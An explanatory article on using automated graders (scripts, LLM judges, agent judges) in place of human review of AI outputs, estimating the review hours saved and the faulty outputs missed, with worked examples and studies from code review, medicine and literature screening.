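# Automated grading in place of manual review of AI outputs: the effort it saves and the errors it misses

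## What human reviewers do and what a grader takes over

Automated grading means using software to judge the outputs of an AI system, which people used to do by reading them. Most of these AI systems run on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text or code in response to a written request. A request can have many acceptable answers, and the same model may answer it differently each time, so an answer key settles only some cases. Judging the rest requires reading the outputs, which is slow, so development teams have increasingly used graders for this work. A grader is a test script, language model or agent that scores an output without a person looking at it. Its value depends on how many hours of human work it saves and how many faulty outputs it accepts that a human reviewer would have rejected.

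Human review remains common. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents, meaning LLM systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Among the 31 respondents with deployed systems who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human checking, 52% used language models as judges and 42% used rule-based checks. The sample is small and leans toward people in the researchers' own professional networks, so these percentages are rough.

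### How people review outputs

Review can be informal. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes manual transcript review, in which team members read conversations to get a feel for what goes wrong. They find subtle problems that nobody had written a check for, but coverage is uneven and the process seldom produces a number. To get numbers, teams run more expensive systematic studies in which trained raters grade outputs on a fixed scheme.

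Published research is the best source on who these raters are. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 conference papers in which people had evaluated long-form text from language models. Among papers that gave figures, the median number of raters was three and the median number of outputs was 170. Of the papers that mentioned the raters' backgrounds, half used domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors.

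The instructions range from a few lines to a manual. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of LLM advice, gave lay raters descriptions of what each score means, worked examples and a comprehension check. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) told its raters to read the prompt first, judge each response on its own merits, use the full scale and apply the same standards throughout. In *VISTA* (2025), linguistics undergraduates followed written and video instructions to judge each factual claim in a response separately against reference documents.

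Many teams that want to automate an existing review will have no such document to start from. Only about half of the papers that Mei and colleagues examined included guidelines for raters. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers, and found that rater training was mentioned for 19% of them. Studies that evaluated models gave less detail than studies that built datasets. Raters may have been trained even if a paper doesn't mention it, but without a written account, only they know what standard they applied.

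Raters usually record brief judgments. In the papers Mei and colleagues sampled, the most common forms were a yes-or-no judgment (26% of papers), a choice between two outputs (22%), a Likert scale, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (22%), and a numeric score (21%). When raters disagree, researchers have to combine their verdicts into one. About 30% of the papers explained how they did this, most often by majority vote, so the human verdict on an output may be a composite that no single rater gave.

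The time a reviewer spends on each output depends on its length and how much they have to look up. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* estimated two to five minutes per item. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid raters $20 for 20 questions and estimated the hourly rate at around $35, which implies under two minutes per question.

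### Scoring a system and catching its faults

A team may read outputs to estimate how good the system is overall, or to catch each faulty output before it does harm. The effort a grader could save differs greatly between the two.

A hypothetical team produces 2,000 outputs per release, 100 of them faulty. Each output takes six minutes to read, somewhat longer than in the studies above, which would suit long outputs or ones with facts to check. Reading everything takes 200 hours. If the team only wants to know the proportion of faulty outputs, it can read a random sample of 170, the median sample size in published studies, in 17 hours. The estimate will usually fall within about three percentage points of the true 5%. That may be precise enough to spot a badly broken release, but not to rank two similar ones.

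Those 17 hours stop very few faulty outputs from reaching users. On average, a random sample of 170 outputs will contain eight or nine of the 100 faulty ones, and the rest will go out unread. Catching faults requires judging every output before it takes effect. Pan and colleagues describe deployments that work this way. In one, an agent recommends how to handle problems in a running computer system, and engineers decide whether to carry out the recommendation.

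Code review, the most familiar case of item-by-item checking, shows what happens when output grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, a period in which AI came to write about 90% of proposed code changes. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold over its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, and around half of all changes got a human approval with no comment. A person's approval of an output is therefore weak evidence that they studied it.

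In the example, a grader that only estimates quality replaces at most 17 hours of reading per release, while one that catches faults could replace up to 200. Much of the benefit of automating estimation is that the team can measure quality after every change to the system instead of once per release. Using a grader to catch faults could save more time but is riskier, because each faulty output it passes goes to somebody.

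### Test scripts, LLM judges and agents

A grader takes over reading the outputs and judging them. People still have to decide what counts as a fault, write that down, and supply the reference labels, which are the human verdicts they check the grader against.

Test scripts are the oldest kind of grader. A script compares the output, or the state of the computer system after the AI has acted, with an expectation that a person specified in advance. It may look for an exact string, run unit tests on generated code or query a database. It returns pass or fail, or a score that adds up several checks. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose final message says a flight is booked. The test checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Scripts are fast, cheap and reproducible, but literal. An Anthropic researcher found that rigid grading on the benchmark CORE-Bench penalized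 the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, one of several defects in that evaluation.

An LLM judge is a large language model given instructions or a scoring guide, and it can score open-ended text that a script could not. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, list its inputs as the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item itself and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge can return a result, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The evaluation may be pointwise (score one output alone), pairwise (choose the better of two) or listwise (rank a whole set). Pointwise and pairwise results can conflict, as when a judge gives output A a 5 and output B a 4 but does not prefer A in a direct comparison. Catching faults calls for pointwise evaluation, because the better of two answers can still be wrong.

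The optional reference answer can make a large difference. In a small test on math questions, Zheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's model GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments with the standard prompt. That fell to 3 of 20 when they had GPT-4 solve each problem on its own and added its solution to the prompt as a reference. Current models are far better at mathematics, but the experiment used the same model in both conditions, so it isolates the effect of what the judge receives.

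Some verdicts depend on evidence that is not in the text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the ordinary LLM judge as *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the output under evaluation, *C* is the material supplied with it and *ŷ* is the verdict. If *x* is an agent's account of having repaired a file, *x* and *C* may not show whether the file now works. If *x* recommends a drug dose, the current prescribing information may be missing from *C* and from what the judge learned in training.

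An agent that acts as a grader can gather that evidence. In the formulation of You and colleagues, it starts from a state *s*₀ that contains the output and any initial context. At each step *t* it selects a check *a*ₜ, such as running the code, opening a file or retrieving a document. It adds the finding *o*ₜ to its state before the next step, and bases its verdict on the final state. It can return its findings with the verdict so that a person can inspect them. Asking a model for the same overall score five times and taking a vote does not make it an agent in this sense, because the repetition adds no check. When You and colleagues compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks, the gains were uneven, although those benchmarks mostly tested preferences between answers and gave little scope for looking things up.

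Anthropic recommends scripts wherever they work, LLM judges where scripts don't or where a team needs more flexibility, and human graders for additional validation. More than one kind of grader may check the same output. For a customer-service agent, a script can confirm that a refund went through while an LLM judge scores the tone of the conversation.

### The MT-Bench result

LLM judges spread largely because of evidence that their verdicts resembled human ones. The best-known result comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight raters, mostly graduate students, saw pairs of answers without the models' names and cast about 3,000 votes for the better answer or a tie. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers under very similar instructions. The researchers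 gave it each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

Agreement here means the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same vote on a randomly chosen question. On the first part of each question, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, against 50% for random voting. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for random voting. GPT-4 therefore agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other, and it could grade far more answers than a panel of graduate students could.

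The 85% agreement figure leaves out about a third of the comparisons, so it mostly reflects the clearer cases. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The raters chose the answer they preferred, which is a different task from deciding whether an answer contains a fault. Researchers have since questioned what agreement shows. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, for example, found that where one label was rare, percentage agreement was high but agreement corrected for chance was low.

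Researchers still adopted LLM judges quickly, and half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read in full used them. Their wider count, which relied on language models to classify papers, suggests that human evaluation became less common over the same period. At the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 192 of 289 papers on long-form text generation (about two-thirds) included human evaluation, compared with 351 of 806 (44%) in 2025.

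### The example batch and its errors

Suppose the team with 2,000 outputs now runs a grader on all of them. The grader flags 275 outputs as faulty and passes the other 1,725. Sorting both sets by whether each output really was faulty gives four groups.

| | Truly faulty | Truly sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader flags | 85 | 190 (false alarms) | 275 |
| Grader passes | 15 (false passes) | 1,710 | 1,725 |
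| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

A false pass is a faulty output that the grader accepts, and a false alarm is a sound output that it rejects or flags. The error rate, or prevalence, describes the system under review and is the share of all outputs that are truly faulty (100 of 2,000, or 5%). The catch rate, called sensitivity or recall in other fields, describes the grader and is the share of truly faulty outputs that it flags (85 of 100, or 85%). A real team never sees the "truly" columns directly and has to fill them in from reference labels, which can be wrong because people miss faults too.

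The number of false passes depends on the error rate as well as the catch rate. Here, 2,000 outputs × 5% faulty × 15% missed = 15 false passes. If the next release had twice as many faulty outputs and the grader still caught 85% of them, 30 would get through.

The choice of denominator also changes how good the grader looks. Its 15 false passes are 15% of the faulty outputs but only 0.9% of the outputs it passed. Its 190 false alarms are 10% of the sound outputs but 69% of the outputs it flagged, so a person reviewing the flagged outputs will find more than two sound ones for every faulty one.

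The table also shows the difference between the two purposes of review, estimating quality and catching faulty outputs. The grader's raw result is a poor estimate of quality because it flags 13.75% of outputs when 5% are faulty. With 190 false alarms and 15 false passes, it flags 175 too many outputs. A team that knew the size of that gap could subtract it. A different grader with 15 false passes and only 15 false alarms would flag exactly 100 outputs and report the correct error rate of 5%, but the same number of faulty outputs would still reach users.

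## How to measure the review time saved

The grader in the example passes 1,725 of 2,000 outputs, or 86% of the batch. The team will save less than 86% of its review hours, because running the grader also takes human work. The time saved is the time people would otherwise have spent reading, minus the time they spend on that work.

### Hours before and hours after

The calculation compares two totals for the same batch:

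Hours before = outputs × minutes to read each ÷ 60

Hours after = hours spent on flagged outputs + audit sample + test labels + upkeep + disputes

Net review saving = 1 − (hours after ÷ hours before)

A person has to read flagged outputs because many of them are sound. For the audit sample, a person reads a random selection of the outputs the grader passed to find out what it misses. Test labels are reference labels the team collects to check a new or altered grader. Upkeep includes changing the scoring guide, repairing broken scripts and retesting when a vendor replaces the model behind an LLM judge. Disputes arise when a developer contests a rejection or two reviewers disagree, and someone has to reread the output.

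Labeling time is easy to leave out because teams tend to treat labeling as a one-time task. In the common routine, as Kim (2026) describes it in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, experts rate a convenience sample, and researchers show that the LLM judge agrees with them and then use the judge alone. Kim proposes that people keep rating a planned subsample in every evaluation. Even a team that prefers the common routine will need new labels when its product, its users' requests or its judge changes.

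The table gives the hours per release for the example batch. The size of the audit depends on how precisely the team wants to measure its rate of false passes. The hours for test labels and upkeep are assumptions, and the hours for labels are one release's share of a larger labeling effort. The last two columns show the net review saving if the hours in that row alone were halved or doubled.

| Human work per release | Hours | Saving if halved | Saving if doubled |
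|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading 275 flagged outputs | 27.5 | 67% | 47% |
| Auditing 300 passed outputs | 30 | 68% | 45% |
| Labels for testing the grader | 10 | 63% | 55% |
| Upkeep, including disputes | 12 | 63% | 54% |
| Total | 79.5 | | |

The team spends 79.5 hours instead of 200, a net review saving of about 60%. The grader's speed hardly affects this saving. If the grader scored an output in six seconds and a human reader took six minutes, it would be 60 times faster per item, but the team's hours would fall only 2.5-fold. Making the grader another ten times faster would not reduce the 79.5 hours.

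Of the four entries, the audit affects the result most, closely followed by the reading of flagged outputs. Reading each flagged output could take longer than the assumed six minutes if the reviewer has to work out whether a subtle complaint is justified, or less time if the grader marks the exact sentence at issue.

The figure for hours before matters most, and it should count only the reading the team would actually have done without the grader. If reviewers used to read only half of the 2,000 outputs, the saving drops from 60% to about 20%, and if they read fewer than 795, there is no saving. A team that used to estimate quality from a sample of 170, in 17 hours, would now take almost five times as long, though it would also catch far more faults.

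Small batches save less because the audit, labels and upkeep still take the same 52 hours. With 1,000 outputs per release, the saving falls to 34%. Faster reading also reduces the saving. At two minutes per output, close to the pace of the MT-Bench raters, reading the original batch takes only 67 hours, but upkeep still takes 12, so the saving is 48%. If the team spent 60 hours building the grader and spread them over ten releases, the saving in the original example would fall from 60% to 57%.

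The formula doesn't count missed faults, which is a serious gap. A grader that passed every output would leave no flagged outputs to read, so its net review saving would be 74%. That is higher than the saving from the grader in the example, even though this grader would catch none of the 100 faulty outputs.

### Work saved over sampling

Literature screening has a measure that does penalize misses. Researchers preparing a systematic review, which gathers every study on a question, have to sift thousands of abstracts for the few that are relevant, and a classifier can discard some of them unread. Work saved over sampling (WSS) is the share of items that nobody has to read, minus the share of relevant items lost. The formula in *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) is:

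WSS = (TN + FN) ÷ *N* − (1 − recall)

TN is the number of irrelevant items that the classifier discards, FN is the number of relevant items it discards, and N is the total number of items. For a grader, the relevant items are the faulty outputs, and recall is the catch rate. The grader in the example passes 1,710 sound outputs and 15 faulty ones, so the share of outputs that reviewers don't read is 1,725 ÷ 2,000 = 0.8625. It misses 15% of the faulty outputs, so WSS is 0.8625 − 0.15, or about 0.71.

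WSS subtracts the reduction in reading that a team could get without a grader, for the same share of missed faults, by skipping outputs at random. A team that leaves a random 15% of its outputs unread will miss 15% of the faults on average. The grader that passes everything saves all the reading but misses every fault, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0.

WSS figures from different batches are hard to compare. Screening studies usually fix recall at 95%, as *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification* (2006) did for 15 drug topics, so the example's 0.71 at 85% recall isn't comparable with their figures. The share of relevant items also limits the maximum WSS. At 95% recall, a classifier that discarded every irrelevant item would score about 0.90 if 5% of the items were relevant, but less than 0.5 if half were. *An Analysis of Work Saved over Sampling* (Kusa,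 Lipani and colleagues, 2023) normalized WSS to allow comparison and showed that the result equals the true negative rate, the share of irrelevant items that the classifier discards. In the example that is 1,710 of 1,900, or 0.90. Two graders can have the same true negative rate and still miss very different numbers of faults, so the catch rate should be reported with it.

Studies also differ on which reading to count and whether to subtract missed items. The measure in *Improving Active Learning in Systematic Reviews* (2018) includes the items people screen by hand and requires a recall of at least 95%, but subtracts nothing for misses. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations* (2026) does subtract them. It also cautions that the percentage of articles screened by hand during training understates the total burden, since people still have to read the articles the classifier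 predicts are relevant.

A team evaluating AI outputs must likewise choose whether to count audited outputs as read. If it counts the 300 in its audit, 1,425 of the 2,000 outputs go unread. The audit will find two or three of the 15 false passes on average, which raises the catch rate slightly. WSS is then about 0.59, compared with 0.71 for the grader alone.

WSS counts items, so converting it to hours requires an assumption about reading speed. *Assessing the Ability of ChatGPT to Screen Articles for Systematic Reviews* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 would spare reviewers 701 of 1,089 papers in one dataset, and converts this to 11.7 hours by assuming about a minute per paper. According to *A semi-supervised approach using label propagation to support citation screening*, an experienced reviewer needs 30 seconds on average but may need several minutes on a complex topic. The 701 papers would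 take about 6 hours to screen at 30 seconds each and 35 hours at three minutes each. The hours reported in this literature are often estimates of this kind, including those in *Performance and usability of machine learning for screening in systematic reviews*, which were derived from simulations of three screening tools.

### Logged time and remembered time

Asking people afterwards how much time they saved is a poor substitute for timing the work. The best evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial of AI coding tools by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 developers listed real tasks in software projects they knew well. The 246 tasks averaged two hours each, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could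 use AI. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer.

The developers judged time reasonably well in general, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the time those tasks took. They misjudged the difference that AI made, which is harder to see because a person does each task only once, with AI or without it. The trial's result also relies on self-reports, since the developers recorded how long they had worked on each task. A reviewer's note that an output took seven minutes is therefore usable data, and much stronger evidence than the same reviewer's impression that the grader has halved the work.

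The researchers also labeled 128 screen recordings by activity, then dropped those with rule-breaking, long technical failures or a gap of more than 20% between recorded and reported time, which left 74. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. A grader may likewise shift reviewers' time from reading outputs to checking the grader's explanations, and a timesheet with one line for "review" would not show this change.

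The slowdown is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among ten returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). The researchers think the true speed-up was probably larger, because people had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some also found it hard to report their time because they did unrelated work while an agent ran.

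Newer self-reports are much higher, but they have the same weakness that the first trial exposed. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

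Review time is best measured in minutes of active human work. The clock should start when a reviewer opens an output, pause when the reviewer turns to something else, and stop at the verdict. Time spent looking up facts, settling disputes and repairing the grader should be recorded separately. Timestamps in review software are a poor substitute because they include the hours an item spent waiting for someone. They may also record bot activity. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bots produced about 38% of the review records and half of the comments.

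### Comparing the two workflows

The simplest study compares logged review hours for a few releases before and a few releases after automated grading began. Anything else that changed in the meantime will affect the result. For example, the new outputs may be shorter or less often faulty, or the reviewers may have had more practice.

He and colleagues show how large such effects can be, although they measured code production, not review. Code changes per developer at their company rose 2.09-fold. The researchers then compared each developer who took up AI tools with the same person's earlier record, and adjusted for changes among colleagues in the same month. That left a 1.46-fold increase. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI. Comparing users directly with non-users would also have been misleading, because the early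 adopters were far more productive even before they had the tools. A review team can use the same design by introducing the grader to one product at a time and comparing those products with the ones still waiting for it.

In a crossover study, each reviewer works both with and without the grader. One person reads outputs 1 to 100 unaided and then 101 to 200 with the grader's verdicts on screen, while a colleague uses the grader first. This cancels out the effects of practice and of differences in reading speed between the two people. But a reviewer who has spent a day with the grader's explanations may keep looking for the same kinds of fault without it. The design can measure whether a grader's notes make reading faster, but not the larger gain from outputs that nobody reads.

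A team can measure that gain by assigning outputs to workflows at random. It might have people read 200 of the 2,000 in full and send the rest through the grader, with people reading only what the grader flags. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in length and difficulty, and the 200 human verdicts can double as reference labels. The comparison will still overstate the saving unless the team adds the time spent on the audit, labels and upkeep, which isn't tied to any single output. In the example, people would spend 6 minutes per output in the first group and an average of 0.8 minutes in the second, which looks like a saving of 86%. Adding the shared time reduces the saving to 60%.

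A trial can also assign each person to one workflow or the other. Becker and colleagues list this as an option for future trials because participants could no longer hold back particular tasks. They expect it to make the selection of participants worse and the estimates less precise. A review team with three raters, the median in published evaluations, is too small for this design.

All of these designs can mistake careless reading for fast reading. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, deals with this by comparing the time taken to reach the same result. Participants received one of two AI models at random and had eight hours of active time to make the same program run faster. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A team could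 apply this method to review by giving two groups of reviewers the same batch with known faults and comparing the hours each group takes to catch, say, 80 of them.

### When the volume of outputs grows

When grading takes little effort, teams grade more, which can inflate the estimated saving. Suppose the example team starts grading 2,000 outputs after every change to its system, ten times per release. Multiplying 20,000 outputs by six minutes gives 2,000 hours of reading "avoided", but nobody would have done that reading. METR similarly distinguishes between the gain from AI on the tasks people used to do, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. These three can differ widely when people add many tasks that take little effort. The extra grading may be well worth doing, but it doesn't free up any of the 200 hours.

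Growth in the outputs that do need review takes up reviewers' hours. If the example team's volume grew 3.1-fold, as the number of code changes did in He and colleagues' study, it would have 6,200 outputs per release. At the same rates, the grader would flag about 850 of them, which would take 85 hours to read. The audit, labels and upkeep would still take 52 hours, for a total of 137. Reading everything would take 620 hours, so the net review saving would rise from 60% to 78%. But the reviewers would work 58 hours more per release than before the growth, which would use up almost half of the time the grader had saved them.

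If the team also keeps auditing the same proportion of passed outputs, the audit grows from 30 hours to 93. Total human time is then 200 hours, the same as when people read every output. False passes also rise from 15 to about 46, even though the catch rate hasn't changed. A percentage saving may not show any of this, so a team should report total human hours next to it.

At the real company, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size, although they went through no more rounds of revision. Because reviews did not get faster, He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human review.

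The strain extends beyond one firm. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites activity data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, collected by the analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers were getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. He and colleagues found no comparable damage. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of quick fixes. Both measures depend on somebody noticing the fault quickly, so they can miss defects that surface later.

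## Savings that studies have reported

Most studies that report a saving compare the time or money a grader needs for a task with what people would need for the same task. In three such comparisons, one from medicine and two from literature screening, the grader needed about 96% less time or money. None recorded the total hours staff worked before and after adopting the grader, so none gives a net review saving.

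### Physicians' ratings of record summaries

Some hospitals use language models to summarize a patient's past notes for the doctor about to see them. Checking such a summary is slow because the reviewer also has to read the notes. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested whether an LLM judge could do the checking. They used 200 summaries that seven physicians had rated in an earlier study, although not every physician rated every summary. The notes behind a typical summary ran to about 3,000 words. The physicians' scoring guide had nine criteria, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization, and eight of them were scored from 1 to 5.

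The researchers gave several language models the same notes, summaries and scoring guide. They used 160 of the summaries to develop prompts and train models, and kept 40 for testing. The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in its prompt. It took an average of 22 seconds per evaluation, 96% less than the roughly 600 seconds a physician took. Each evaluation cost 5 cents, compared with $50 for ten minutes of a physician's time at $300 an hour. The judge's intraclass correlation with the physicians, which measures how consistently raters score the same items, was 0.818 out of a possible 1. In the earlier study, the physicians' correlation with one another was 0.867.

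The 22 seconds is for one run of the judge, but the 0.818 correlation is between the median of seven runs and the median of the seven physicians' scores. Seven runs would still take only about two and a half minutes of computing and cost 35 cents. A hospital that ran the judge only once per summary would save about 30 cents, but the correlation might not hold.

The correlation is also a poor guide to how many bad summaries the judge would pass. Croxford and colleagues used a form that measures consistency, so a judge that scored every summary exactly one point higher than the physicians did would get a perfect 1. Their judge's scores typically matched the physicians' or exceeded them by a point. Scoring too high by the same amount each time does no harm if a hospital only wants to know which of two summarizing systems is better. But if the hospital blocks every summary that scores below 3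 for accuracy, a judge that scores one point too high will pass the ones that deserved a 2. The study reports agreement on scores but not the share of faulty summaries the judge would catch.

The 96% figure leaves out most of the human work. Physicians first had to agree on the scoring guide and then rate summaries with it. Seven full sets of ratings for 200 summaries would be 1,400 evaluations, or 233 hours at ten minutes each, so the judge might have to replace up to 1,400 physician evaluations before it saved as much time as the ratings took. Another hospital could reuse the guide and the prompt, but it would need some ratings of its own, since the researchers had not yet tested the judge on this task at other health systems. The researchers also needed the physicians' ratings to tell good models from weak ones. With the same guide, the correlation with those ratings ranged from about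 0.18 for the weakest models to 0.82 for the best.

If a hospital had the same proportions as the example batch, physicians would still have to read 575 of every 2,000 summaries, the 275 that the judge flagged and 300 for the audit. Their reading would fall by 71%, not counting time spent on labels or upkeep. The researchers also tested a more cautious arrangement, in which the judge replaced one of the seven physicians on the panel. Agreement within the panel did not change significantly, and the swap saves 14% of the panel's hours.

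Having several copies of o3-mini discuss each summary did not help. One copy was inclined to score high, another was inclined to score low, and a third settled the result. Each evaluation took 69 seconds and cost 16 cents, about three times as much as with the single judge, and the correlation fell to 0.768. In one case the single judge gave a summary 3 for organization, as the physicians had, because one event was out of order, but the copies agreed on a 5.

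A more recent study in Germany had less favorable results. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) worked out what would have happened if a language model judge had replaced the expert panels at a university hospital. They tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, because European data-protection rules restrict sending patient records to outside servers. For each type of evaluation, they picked a judge that agreed well with the experts. These judges still gave a different score from the experts in 57% of cases and chose a different winner in 42% of comparisons between two texts. The judges also missed 10% of the errors in letters to patients that the experts had marked as major or critical (confidence interval 5% to 18%).

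Many of the changed scores moved by a point or less on average, so the 57% matters less to a team that only needs a rough ranking. The missed errors are more serious. The judge that caught 90% of them also raised many false alarms, which people would have to read. Other combinations of model and prompt caught as few as 13%. Pakull and colleagues conclude that the better judges could sort texts for expert review but should not work alone. They did not time anyone, so the hours this would save are unknown. They also did not test commercial models, the strongest of which may do better.

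LLM judges seem to do best where the categories are clear. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of AI conversations with surgical patients, reports 93.1% agreement between physicians and a judge that sorted cases into the same four categories. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.852.

### Hours and costs in literature screening

Screening studies for a literature review is more like finding individual faults than scoring a whole system, because any relevant study that is missed is left out of the review. The time figures in this field are of mixed quality.

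Cao, Sang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is all you need*, built prompts called ScreenPrompt that make a language model check an article against each of a review's inclusion and exclusion criteria before deciding whether to include it. They tested the prompts on ten published reviews with more than 170,000 articles in total, using the original reviewers' decisions as reference labels. For a review of 7,000 articles, they estimated that traditional screening by two people would take 530 hours and cost $10,000, while the language model finished in a day for $430.

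Cao and colleagues estimate that one person would need 18.8 hours to screen the abstracts for a review with 2,257 articles, and 1,087 hours for a review with 130,436. Both figures work out to 30 seconds per abstract, which suggests that they were calculated by assuming a fixed time per abstract. Four experienced researchers screened articles for the study, but they did so to show how accurate people are. The dollar figures are the estimated hours multiplied by an hourly wage of $20.

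The study later appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* with revised figures. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute where one of the researchers works, reports in *Leveraging Large Language Models for More Efficient Systematic Reviews* (2025) that one person would need 10 to 83 hours to screen a review's abstracts, depending on its size, and 34 to 1,298 hours to screen the full articles. The language model finished either task within 24 hours. It cost $17 to $157 for abstracts, compared with $195 to $1,667 for a person. The University of Toronto's *Researchers use AI to speed reviews of existing evidence* also describes the savings as estimates, with the model costing roughly a tenth as much as human screeners.

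In the published version, the abstract prompt caught 97.7% of the relevant articles and correctly discarded 85.2% of the irrelevant ones. A person still has to reject the irrelevant articles it keeps, which would number about 1,000 in a review of 7,000 abstracts, nearly all of them irrelevant. At 30 seconds each, this would take more than eight hours, and longer if someone had to open the full text. The comparison between 530 hours and one day leaves out this work, and the day is computing time, when nobody needs to be present.

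The human time a team saves depends on how it uses the model. The Vector Institute describes three options. If the model is the sole reviewer, people do no screening. If it replaces one of the two people who normally screen each article, the human workload halves. If it filters the articles first and people screen the rest, they have 66% to 95% fewer to read. The savings from the second and third options are the ones to compare with a net review saving, though they leave out the work of setting up and checking the model.

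Designing the prompt took substantial work. In the published study, the researchers read the model's explanations, found where its reasoning went wrong, rewrote the instructions and tested each version on labeled articles. A plain prompt caught 49.0% of the relevant abstracts, so about half of the final catch rate came from the prompt design. A change of model can undo this work. In the preprint, one version of GPT-4 caught 94.5% of the relevant abstracts in the development set, while two later versions caught 83.5% and 79.5% with the same prompt. All three models are old now, but a team that had switched to a later one without retesting would have missed a large share of its relevant studies without knowing it.

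The comparison with the best timing data comes from the American Gastroenterological Association, which writes treatment guidelines for specialists in digestive diseases. In *Large Language Model-Supported Systematic Reviews to Augment Clinical Guideline Development*, Chung, Saberzadeh-Ardestani and colleagues (2025) had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, screen abstracts independently. They built the system using a 2021 guideline for Crohn's disease and tested it on the 2025 update, for which two experienced reviewers also screened abstracts by hand while the researchers recorded the time. MDedge's *Large Language Models Cut Time, Cost of Guideline Development*, a medical news article, reports that the models screened 4,377 abstracts in 48 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours by hand, and flagged 418, including all 25 relevant trials.

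The fall from 13 hours to 48 minutes is a 94% reduction, but the 48 minutes is again computing time. People must still check the 418 flagged abstracts, 393 of which were not among the relevant trials. The reviewers had averaged just under 11 seconds per abstract, or about half that if the 13 hours covers two complete readings. If they checked the flagged abstracts at 11 seconds each, they would need about an hour and a quarter, and the saving would be 90%. At a minute each, they would need seven hours, and the saving would be 46%. A minute may be realistic, because the models have already removed the abstracts that a person could reject at a glance.

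The recorded speed of 11 seconds per abstract also casts doubt on Cao and colleagues' estimates. At that speed, their estimate of the human hours needed for abstract screening would fall by almost two-thirds. The task probably explains part of the gap, because the gastroenterologists wanted only randomized controlled trials, which are usually labeled as such in the abstract. Chung and colleagues caution that the system needs more testing on other kinds of study.

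Finding all 25 trials is limited evidence, because a system that caught only 89% of relevant trials would still do so about one time in 20. The researchers tested four more topics, and the system again found every trial, bringing the total to 83 out of 83. If the topics are equally difficult, a true catch rate much below 96% is unlikely. An evaluation team whose grader catches all 25 known faults in a test has only as much evidence as the researchers had after the first topic.

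Other studies have found less consistent results. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compared three models on five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash cut the number of abstracts for people to read by 62% to 97% and kept at least 90% of the relevant studies. Qwen 2.5 cut the reading by 76% to 99% but kept only 77% to 89% of the relevant studies, so workload figures alone would have ranked the model that lost the most studies first. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, a review of this research, found several methods that caught more than 95% of relevant studies but none that consistently reached 99%, its threshold for replacing human screening.

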